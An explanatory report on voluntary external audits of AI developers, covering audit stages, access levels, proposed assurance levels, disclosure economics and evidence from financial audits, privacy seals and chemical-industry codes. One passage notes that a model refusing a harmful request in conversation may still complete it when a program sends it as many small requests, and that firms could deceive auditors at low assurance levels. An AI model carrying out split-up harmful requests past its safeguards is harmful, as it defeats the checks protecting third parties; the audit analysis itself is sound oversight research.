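# Voluntary external audits of AI systems: why firms accept them, and whether transparent models are easier to audit

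## What an external audit of an AI system is

An external audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the company behind it, by an independent third party. The auditor then concludes whether the company's claims are true or whether it meets a given standard. Investors have long relied on audits of company accounts, and food, consumer goods and aircraft go through comparable checks. AI audits are new and mostly voluntary, meaning no law requires them, though customers, insurers or officials may press for them. For example, six large AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

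Auditors may face very different systems. A lender may use a statistical model to predict from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. This model has one task, and its typical failures, unfair refusals and bad loans, are easy to name. Millions of people may use a company's general-purpose chatbot for anything from homework to programming. Because the chatbot has no single task, its auditor must start by deciding which of its many possible failures matter.

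### Who does the checking

Most checking happens inside the firm. The lender's own analysts can test whether the scores predict repayment and whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups. They know the system, can question the people who built it, and don't have to reveal trade secrets to outsiders. Farley and Lansang (2025), in the law-journal note *AI Auditing*, cite Amazon, where an internal review in 2015 stopped a résumé-screening system that discriminated. But they point out that an internal team can choose a standard the system already meets and publish only the good results. Company lawyers may even prefer that nobody check, since knowing about a defect can create liability.

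A firm can also hire a contractor for a particular job. The chatbot company might pay security specialists to try to make the model write working attack code. The contractor brings skills the firm lacks, but the firm usually chooses the question and decides what to do with the findings. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to two rounds of internal testing, one of the model's capabilities and one of its safeguards.

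Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the developers fixed some of the problems the testers found. Ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, develop shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

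Some researchers audit a system without the firm's invitation. They have no obligations to the firm, but they see only what a customer sees, and the firm can block their access. Farley and Lansang report that in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying whether its advertising system amplified political misinformation.

An external auditor combines parts of these roles. The auditor is an outsider whom the firm admits, who sees more than a customer does and reaches an independent conclusion. How independent an auditor can be when the firm chooses and pays them is a separate problem. Terminology varies. Farley and Lansang use "third-party" only for the uninvited researchers and "external" for auditors the firm hires, whereas most writers on AI call anyone outside the firm a third party.

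### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation is any measurement of what a model or system does, such as running ten thousand old applications through the credit model and counting the errors, or giving the chatbot a set of hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. An auditor may use such results but also judges claims and conduct, such as whether the lender retested its model after changing its data supplier, or whether the chatbot company followed its own rules before release.

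The difference has caused confusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, once felt obliged to explain in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, counts METR's later review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits of a leading AI developer, although at the lowest of its four levels.

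Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and give several examples. The chatbot on the public website may be well guarded while a version with fewer filters serves a large customer or the company's own engineers. The company may relax a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry out the pieces when a program sends them as a series of small requests. The public interface may be secure while thieves can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from a poorly protected server. The same error can occur with the lender, whose model may treat applicants evenly while branch staff override the scores.

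### One audit from start to finish

An audit begins with scoping, in which the auditor and the firm agree on the systems and risks to examine, the standard to apply, and who may see and publish the results. The standard can come from law, industry practice or the firm's own promises. For the lender, the question might be whether applicants with the same finances get the same answer in every district. The firm has the most freedom at this stage. It can refuse the audit, usually without anyone outside knowing, or it can limit what the audit covers. The lender, for example, could allow an audit of its consumer loans but exclude its small-business loans, where the problems may be.

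Next, the firm gives the auditors access to accounts, documents and people to talk to. Delays cause many of the problems at this step. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers of advanced models seldom get more than a few weeks, sometimes only days. Low limits on the number of queries slow them further, and a developer that updates the model during the test can invalidate earlier results.

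Then the auditor gathers evidence. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose customers complain about high premiums, and almost the same audit would work for the lender. The auditor uses the complaints to write a set of invented applications, and finds that people in certain parts of town get worse offers. A customer or journalist could do this too, but an auditor with access to the firm's records can also find the cause. In the insurer's case, it is old data from a time when those districts had many young drivers and therefore more accidents. For a lender, it might be old data on defaults that followed a factory closure. The chatbot's auditor would run private tests, try to break the safeguards, and compare the written policies with what employees describe in interviews.

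A firm can still withhold documents from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, which is established practice in financial auditing. The auditor should also state in the report what they did not examine and why.

The firm then sees the draft findings and replies. It may correct factual errors, supply missing context and dispute the reasoning. In practice, it often fixes faults before publication. Under the proposal, the auditor records the firm's objections, and an arbitrator settles disputes that would otherwise delay the report. Without such rules, the firm has another chance to delay the report or bargain over its wording.

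The audit ends with a report, which goes in full to the board and senior executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public gets a summary of the audit's scope, its conclusions and how much confidence they deserve, ideally with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

Much of an external audit depends on the firm's consent, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the step-by-step reasoning the models write before answering, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts could be made public, METR wrote one public report, which the companies saw a week before publication.

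The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Each could also remove or anonymise non-public details about itself, and METR flagged a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

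### What the auditor can see

With output-only access, often called black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, for example by submitting invented applications to the lender or typing questions into the chatbot. Most outside testers of advanced AI get no more access than this.

Inside access covers everything behind the outputs. Gray-box access gives a partial view of the model at work, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, architecture and all its internal computations. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to the material surrounding the model, which includes training data, source code, logs, incident reports, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. An auditor can have this access with or without a view of the model. For example,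 an auditor could have a complete copy of the credit model without knowing which past loans it was trained on, or read every memo at the lender without learning the model's formula.

Auditors of chatbots often also want a version of the model without its safeguards. When a chatbot refuses to answer a question about dangerous viruses, auditors learn little about what it could answer if someone bypassed the safeguards.

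A voluntary auditor has only the access that the contract grants, but officials may be able to demand more. According to an April 2026 summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, draft European Union rules would let the authorities require a provider to open its model weights and hosting infrastructure and to grant every level of access that its own employees have.

### Four levels of assurance

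Two auditors can both report that they found nothing wrong and deserve very different amounts of trust. An assurance level rates how much confidence a conclusion warrants, given the auditor's access, the scope of the work and how much the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The chatbot would qualify and the credit model would not, but the reasoning applies to both. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the readiness column gives their view as of January 2026.

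| Level | Time and typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several model versions, written reasoning, a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including that it hides nothing | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
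| AAL-3, high | Several years; full view of all models, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little: that nobody has a wholly new evasion method or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

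Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. They judged that neither the technology nor the organisations needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 existed yet.

The important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company that tried to deceive them would probably succeed. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through the public interface produced no evidence that the chatbot can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but it is almost no evidence about a second model that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not count this as an audit. At AAL-3, the auditor would follow all major training runs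 as they happen and check them against records of computing power, which would make it much harder to hide a model.

An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean the company did well. Conclusions also go out of date because developers change their systems all the time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a certificate to lapse or drop a level when something material changes.

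### Transparency and targeting

People use "transparency" to mean two things. One is model transparency, which is how well a person can tell why a model produces its outputs, either from the model itself or from accurate explanations of it. If the lender uses a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, a clerk can recompute any refusal by hand. Nobody can do that for the chatbot, even with full access to its weights, because an auditor can have billions of numbers and still not understand them.

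Company disclosure is what a firm publishes about its models, tests and incidents. It is separate from how easy a model is to understand. A lender can keep a very simple scorecard secret, and a chatbot company can publish hundreds of pages about a model that no one can explain. Brundage and colleagues mean public disclosure when they argue that transparency alone cannot give people well-founded trust in AI companies. Their argument leaves open whether a model that people can understand would be easier to audit.

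Audit targeting, the choice of where to direct limited effort, also happens in two places. An insurer that can pay for five audits has to choose among fifty lenders, or among the dozen models that one chatbot company runs. Complaints, past incidents and company disclosures can guide that choice. Within a system, the auditor then has to choose which districts and inputs to test in the credit model, or which topics and safeguards to probe in the chatbot. A transparent model might help here, for example by showing that an applicant's postcode has a suspiciously large weight. It might also draw the auditor to the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". At the lender, the auditor could focus entirely on a tidy scorecard while the unfair refusals come from an unwritten rule about which applications staff review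 by hand.

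## Why a firm would accept or refuse an audit

A firm that is free to refuse an audit will usually accept one only if it expects to gain more than it loses. Some losses, such as the auditor's fee, are easy to predict. The main commercial gain is harder to predict because it depends on what customers think of firms that show no audit. If customers assume the worst about these firms, almost every firm has to buy an audit, but if customers give them the benefit of the doubt, a firm with something to hide can say nothing.

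### What a firm can gain

The most direct gain is finding faults before they cause harm. If an auditor tells the lender that old data from a factory closure is distorting its scores, the lender can correct the scores before it refuses thousands of good borrowers. Brundage and colleagues expect some of the benefit to come before the audit, since developers who know that an outsider will examine their safeguards have a reason to build better ones. An auditor who works for several companies may also recognise a weakness that a rival has already fixed. None of this requires publishing the findings, so a firm could get much of it privately from a contractor.

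To win buyers' trust, a firm does have to publish the audit. A hospital that wants to give its staff a chatbot can rarely test one properly, and if a hundred hospitals tried, they would all repeat the same work. One public audit can serve all of them. It could also help the firm win contracts from government agencies and regulated industries. Similarly, in cybersecurity, business customers may ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report (an accountant's review of how the supplier protects data) or a certificate under the security standard ISO 27001, though the law generally requires neither. This example comes from *Enhancing AI Accountability*, a 2024 article by BSA, a software industry body that opposes compulsory AI audits but accepts that some firms will find voluntary ones commercially useful.

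An audit may also help a firm get insurance and defend itself against lawsuits. Insurers have little data on AI failures, and some exclude them from their policies. An auditor can supply some of the missing data. If a customer sues, the firm can cite the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, which is useful while courts have yet to settle what reasonable care means for AI.

An audit can also help a firm's own safety staff. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. A safety manager who wants another two weeks of testing has a stronger case if an outside auditor will later ask why the company cut the tests short. The head of the product team may see the same audit as a nuisance. Whether a company volunteers for an audit can therefore depend on which of them makes the decision.

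### What a firm can lose

The auditor's fee is negligible for a leading AI developer but might matter to a small firm. BSA points out that small firms often lack both the staff to prepare for an audit and the money to pay for it. In any firm, the engineers who know the system best will probably have to answer the auditor's questions, which takes time from their other work.

Delaying a product's release for an audit can cost a firm far more than the audit fee. If a new chatbot would bring in an extra $2 million a day, holding it back for three weeks would cost $42 million in sales, seventy times the upper estimate of $600,000 for a basic audit. BSA expects a shortage of qualified auditors to make audits even slower.

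The firm also has to show outsiders things it normally keeps secret. BSA worries about trade secrets and about customers' personal data, which a firm may have to copy to an auditor with weaker security. Each transfer gives thieves another chance to steal the data. Secure access arrangements can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

A firm may also refuse an audit because it fears a bad result. If the auditor finds that the lender treats one district unfairly, newspapers may report it and customers may leave. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company might even sue an auditor whose honest findings hurt its sales or share price.

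Written findings can also end up in court as proof that the firm knew about a defect, and officials can demand a wide range of a company's files. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI. Agencies use such subpoenas to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each one ran to more than fifty pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Less than two weeks later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety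 probe* (2026).

A confidential audit report on a company's safeguards would probably fall within a demand like this. Investigators could then compare the auditor's list of weaknesses with the company's advertising. Leaving the report with the auditor might not keep it from the FTC, because Curi's source said the agency would also send demands to third-party AI organisations.

This is a weaker reason to refuse an audit than it first appears, because the FTC asked for incident records, which a company has whether or not anyone audits it. An audit adds a clear, independent account of the problems, which hurts a company that ignored the findings but helps one that acted on them.

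Finally, rivals that skip the audit pay no fee, launch sooner, and can make the same claims about safety. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could put careful firms at a disadvantage if only some firms take part. A cheaper alternative is an internal impact assessment, which BSA recommends because existing staff can do it, but customers then have only the firm's word for the result. How much that matters depends on how customers judge a firm that offers no external audit.

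### Why silence should look bad

Two economics papers from 1981 explain why a seller might reveal even poor quality when no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, but buyers cannot look inside before they pay. The seller may be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and prove the lie at no cost.

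Suppose a seller promises that a box holds at least six apples. A buyer can work out that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same logic, a buyer can work out that a box with no label is empty. Buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose there are many AI firms, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm reveals its quality, buyers pay 50 for each. A firm with a quality of 90 can do better by proving it, and so can every other firm above 50. Once they have done so, the silent firms average 25, and those between 25 and 50 now want to reveal their quality too. The average drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until every firm except the worst has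 revealed its quality.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can notice that information is missing. AI audits often meet neither condition, because they are expensive and outsiders often never learn that a company refused one.

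Grossman also limits his argument to claims that someone can check. Nobody can check, for example, a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." A chatbot company that calls its model safe makes much the same kind of claim. An auditor can replace it with a more precise claim that customers can rely on, but the company has to pay for the audit.

### When disclosure costs money

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. In a simple version of the argument, the same firms have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. An audit costs *c* and reveals a firm's quality exactly. A firm with quality *q* earns *q* − *c* if it buys an audit. If it doesn't, it earns the average quality of the unaudited firms, because buyers cannot tell them apart.

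Better firms gain more from an audit, so there is a cutoff, *t*, above which firms buy one and below which they don't. The quality of the unaudited firms runs evenly from 0 to *t*, which makes their average *t*/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff earns the same either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

If an audit costs 10, the quality cutoff for buying one is 20. The worst 20% of firms stay unaudited, and buyers pay each of them 10. A firm with a quality of 30 earns 20 with an audit and 10 without, so it buys one. A firm with a quality of 15 would earn 5 with an audit and 10 without, so it does not. If the cost rises to 50, the cutoff reaches 100 and no firm buys an audit.

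Many of the firms that volunteer would be better off if audits didn't exist. Without audits, every firm would earn 50. When audits are available, a firm with a quality of 55 earns 45 after paying the auditor. It still volunteers, because buyers would value it at 10 if it refused. Only firms with a quality above 60 earn more than they would if audits didn't exist. A firm can therefore volunteer for an audit and still have good reason to lobby against audits.

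The other gains from an audit reduce its net cost. If finding faults early and getting cheaper insurance are worth 4 to every audited firm, the net cost falls from 10 to 6, and only 12% of firms refuse. If these gains exceed the cost, every firm wants an audit, whatever buyers think.

Information from other sources can make a firm less willing to pay for an audit. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties who each know something that an audience wants to know. When disclosure is costly, a party that expects the others to reveal more will, under some conditions, reveal less itself, and the audience can end up worse off for having an extra source. If independent researchers already test a chatbot through its public website, the company may decide it doesn't need an audit.

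When quality is too costly to check, Grossman suggests that sellers can instead offer a warranty against a failure that buyers can easily observe. A car buyer can't judge how well the factory built the engine but will notice if it breaks down. A software company that sells credit models could promise to compensate banks if defaults exceed a stated rate, and buyers would be suspicious of a seller who refused to make that promise. A warranty is much less useful for failures that nobody notices, such as the secret theft of a model's weights.

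### When buyers can't tell why a firm is silent

Unravelling also stops if a firm might have an innocent reason for saying nothing, as Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, argued in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a simple example in which a seller's product test occasionally gives no clear result. The seller announces good results and stays quiet about bad ones, so when he says nothing, buyers cannot tell whether he is hiding a bad result or never got a clear one. They therefore pay slightly more for a bad product than they would if they knew the truth.

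An AI firm might have no audit because it couldn't find an auditor. Suppose audits are free and firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, but a quarter of firms, good and bad alike, can't get an audit. Of every 100 firms, these 25 have an average quality of 50. Among the 75 that can choose, those with a quality below about 33 refuse, which adds another 25 unaudited firms with an average of about 17. The average for all unaudited firms is then about 33, so a firm at the cutoff gains nothing from an audit. Half the firms go unaudited, although only a quarter had no choice. If auditors published their waiting lists, good firms on them could show why they had no audit, and bad firms that had refused one could no longer be mistaken for firms that were waiting.

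These examples assume that a firm already knows its own quality. AI developers often don't, because they do not fully understand the systems they build. Suppose a firm knows no more about its quality than its customers do, and they currently value it at 50. If it has to publish the result of an audit, it will earn 50 on average, minus the audit's cost of 10, so it has no commercial reason to agree.

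If the firm can withhold a bad result, then half the time the result is below 50, and the firm publishes nothing and still earns 50. The other half of the time, it publishes the result and earns 75 on average. Its expected earnings are therefore 62.5, or 52.5 after the cost of the audit. Being able to withhold a report makes a firm more willing to order one, at least until buyers realise that firms are hiding bad results. It also makes it harder to tell whether a firm that publishes nothing had a bad result or was never audited.

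### When buyers don't treat silence as bad news

The argument so far assumes that buyers draw the right conclusions from what they can see. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player had private information and could reveal it or stay silent, and a second player then had to act on what the first had revealed. For example, if the secret were a whole number from 1 to 5 and the first player wanted the second to guess high, a fully sceptical second player would treat silence as a 1.

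Instead, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information. When asked, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A company that buys software every month may get enough feedback to become sceptical, but someone who uses a chatbot at home probably won't, because serious failures are rare and few users find out what an audit would have shown. A column on VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a firm discloses nothing.

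The earlier example can show how much such buyers matter. Suppose half of all buyers value every unaudited firm at 50, as if its silence told them nothing. (This share is an assumption for the example and does not come from the experiment.) The other half are sceptical and value an unaudited firm at the true average, *t*/2. A firm that sells equally to both groups gets the average of the two prices:

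½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/2 = 25 + *t*/4.

A firm at the cutoff must again earn the same with or without an audit:

*t* − *c* = 25 + *t*/4, and therefore *t* = (4/3) × (25 + *c*).

With an audit cost of 10, the cutoff is about 47, compared with 20 when all buyers are sceptical, so almost half the firms stay silent. These firms earn about 37 each, although their average quality is only 23. The unsceptical buyers bear the whole loss because they pay these firms 50.

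The table shows the percentage of firms that stay unaudited at different costs.

| Cost of an audit | All buyers sceptical | Half sceptical | No buyers sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% | 70% |

Making audits cheaper persuades more firms to accept one, but not all. If half the buyers draw no conclusion from the lack of an audit, a third of firms refuse one even when it is free. If no buyer is sceptical of unaudited firms, 40% of firms still buy an audit at a cost of 10, because the best firms gain enough from proving that they are better than average.

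In the same example, careful firms have more reason to worry about rivals who skip the audit when fewer buyers are sceptical. If all buyers are sceptical, a rival with a quality of 5 earns 10. If half are, it earns 37. A firm with a quality of 45 would earn 35 after an audit, so it would also do slightly better by skipping the audit.

### Harm to people who are not customers

In all these examples, quality means quality to the buyer. A business that pays for a chatbot cares whether it writes working code and keeps company data private, but has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the chatbot to attack a hospital's computers. Similarly, the lender's investors want to know whether its scores predict repayment, while the people it wrongly refuses never become customers.

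Suppose an auditor could measure how safe a system is for outsiders, again on a scale from 0 to 100. If buyers don't care about this score, even a 100 leaves the price unchanged, and the firm has spent *c* for nothing. Making buyers more sceptical wouldn't help, because they don't care what the firm is hiding.

Most buyers probably care a little about outsiders' safety. If they pay a fraction *w* of a point for each point of it, a firm at the cutoff *t* earns *wt* − *c* with an audit and *wt*/2 without one, so the cutoff is 2*c*/*w*. With a cost of 10 and *w* at one half, 40% of firms stay out. If *w* is one fifth or less, the cutoff is at least 100 and no firm has a market reason to buy the audit, even though every buyer is fully sceptical and cares somewhat about outsiders.

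Harm to outsiders can still cost a firm money through lawsuits or public anger. It can also hurt the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. But when a disaster at one firm damages all of them, each firm gets only part of the benefit from its own precautions and can hope the others will take theirs.

Customers have even less influence over a developer that hardly sells anything. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that doesn't prioritize selling to businesses or even releasing its systems. They see compulsory audits as a safeguard in case market pressure proves too weak, but warn that a badly designed requirement could burden developers without making anyone safer.

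## Which firms volunteer: evidence from other industries

If an audit shows a firm's quality exactly and customers distrust firms without one, the better firms should volunteer and the worst should stay away. Real audits are less exact, and firms also want them for other reasons, such as getting a loan or calming an angry public. Researchers have studied which firms joined voluntary schemes run by accountants, website certifiers, chemical companies and environmental officials. Some schemes attracted the better firms, while others attracted those with the most to hide or the most to gain from a badge, which is called adverse selection.

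### Audits of company accounts

In 2004, a change in British rules let many small private companies drop an audit that had been compulsory the year before. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used this change to study how a company's choice affected its credit rating. Of the 5,139 companies in their sample, 3,440 kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it at once, according to *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, Lennox's summary for the Singapore accountancy body ISCA.

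The companies that kept the audit had audited accounts in both years, so their accounts were no more reliable than before. The only new information was that they had chosen the audit freely. Their ratings still improved, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit, but the cause is less clear, because raters both lost the assurance of an audit and learned that the company didn't want one.

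The companies that dropped the audit had also paid less for it while it was compulsory, an average of £4,270 compared with £5,680 for those that kept it. The gap remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for company size and the choice of audit firm. The companies that dropped the audit had apparently bought as little auditing as they could. Lennox concludes that compulsory audits have a hidden drawback, because lenders can no longer see which companies would have volunteered.

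This is good evidence that skilled outsiders treat a refusal as bad news, as the unravelling argument predicts. But the raters knew that every company had a free choice, and they could see what it chose, whereas few people would find out if a chatbot company turned an auditor away. A rating also shows only what the raters believed about a company, which may have been wrong.

*The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013) found that riskier British companies were more likely to buy a voluntary audit, as were those that wanted to raise capital and those with higher agency costs, which arise when owners can't easily watch their managers. A company that volunteers may therefore be more willing than others to let outsiders examine it, but no safer.

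Studies of borrowing costs have the same problem. Minnis (2011), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, found that private American firms with audited accounts borrowed more cheaply than firms without. In the dissertation on which the article builds, Minnis used 26,005 yearly sets of accounts, about a quarter of them audited. Audited firms paid 0.64 percentage points less interest, or $6,400 less a year on a loan of $1 million.

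Looking for the reason, Minnis found that lenders gave more weight to figures such as the ratio of earnings to interest payments when an auditor had checked them. This was justified, because audited profits predicted the next year's cash flow better than unaudited ones. Both the saving and the improvement in prediction were larger at smaller firms, which probably have less accounting expertise of their own. If the same holds for AI, a small lender with two analysts would learn more from an auditor than a bank with a large testing department.

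Audited firms differ from unaudited ones in many other ways, which makes the audit's effect on interest rates hard to isolate. Minnis tried to correct for this by using the share of audited firms in each state, assuming that state rules on accountants affect whether a firm gets an audit but not what interest it pays. Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, reports that other researchers doubted this. The share ranged from 8.1% to 38.5% across states, a wider range than rules on accountants could plausibly explain, and it might reflect a state's economy or its banks, which do affect interest rates.

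Cassar also points out that Minnis had no data on the type of loan, the collateral or the owner's credit history. In a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses, Cassar found no significant link between audits and interest rates after controlling for firm size. Large firms pay lower rates and are audited more often, so an audit can appear to lower the rate when size is the real cause. But Cassar also cites a study in which Korean firms paid lower interest rates after switching from unaudited to audited accounts. Comparing a firm with its own past removes many of the differences between firms, though a firm may still order its first audit when its business is improving, which could also lower its rate.

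Two later studies found the opposite of Minnis's result. Tervo and Jokipii (2018), in *The value of a voluntary audit in debt financing*, found that small companies with voluntary audits paid slightly more interest. Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, studied 7,420 small firms between 2006 and 2022 and found that those with voluntary audits paid about 1.7 percentage points more, whether or not they used one of the four largest audit firms.

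An audit can help a firm even if audited firms pay higher interest. Suppose a bank lends to safe firms at 6% without an audit, and to risky firms at 9% only if they are audited. The audited firms pay three points more than the unaudited ones, but they couldn't have borrowed from the bank without the audit. Ichev and colleagues explain their result in much this way. An AI company with a bad safety record might likewise be the first to hire an auditor, because its customers demand one. That is no reason to distrust the audit, as long as the auditor can report bad findings.

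### Badges that were easy to get

People can learn much less about a firm from a badge than the lenders in the accounting studies could learn from its accounts. TRUSTe, an American organisation founded in the 1990s, sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

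He took about half a million of the most visited websites and used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software visited each site, gave it a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed its downloads on an isolated computer to look for spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

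One site with TRUSTe's seal belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and to disguise itself as a printer driver when users tried to delete it. TRUSTe also cleared Gratis Internet after complaints in 2004. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

SiteAdvisor's standards differed somewhat from TRUSTe's. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules, so some of the 50 sites may have broken none of them. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also checked whether sites with the seal did worse only because they were more complicated and so had more ways to fail. Among sites with downloads or email forms, those with the seal were still less trustworthy.

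TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It had withdrawn only two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to demand a change from a member. It also earned a fee for each seal it granted and nothing for a refusal. Researchers later studied the same kind of conflict of interest in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of Edelman's study in a blog post, writing that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. These claims and Edelman's findings can both be true, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still install spyware.

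The seal may have been more informative at first. Of the 61 sites that held it in July 1998, none was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, 3.4% of 1,554 were. Edelman had to assume that sites rated untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so, which makes the early figures uncertain. The pattern fits a scheme that large, respectable companies started and that others joined later to benefit from their reputation. Careful AI companies that adopt an audit badge first could likewise make it valuable to less careful ones.

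A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of the 287 sites with its seal, or 1%, were untrustworthy. With numbers this small, the difference from sites without the seal could be due to chance. BBBOnLine was also slow, built up a backlog, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

The chemical industry ran a scheme with even less checking. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes in a chapter on such programmes that trade associations set environmental codes for their members mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The public may be coming to see the AI industry that way too.

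The chemical manufacturers' association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe more than a hundred management practices that members had to adopt. The codes required companies to reduce their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

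King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. They suggest that the programme could hide poor performance, because every member could point to the same code whatever it did at its plants. The slower progress shows that membership was a poor guide to which companies were improving fastest. It doesn't prove that the code attracted bad companies or made good ones careless, because a company may have joined the association for its lobbying and accepted the code as a condition of membership.

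By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The change shows that the industry saw a need for outside checks. It is hard to tell whether these checks reduced pollution, because the whole industry was becoming cleaner, a trend Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

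### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers firms a more direct reward. Under a policy dating from 1995, it reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds its own violation before an inspector does, reports it promptly and corrects it. The policy is commonly called the audit policy, but the company's own staff can do the checking. It therefore helps show whether firms will report their own violations, but provides little evidence about independent auditors.

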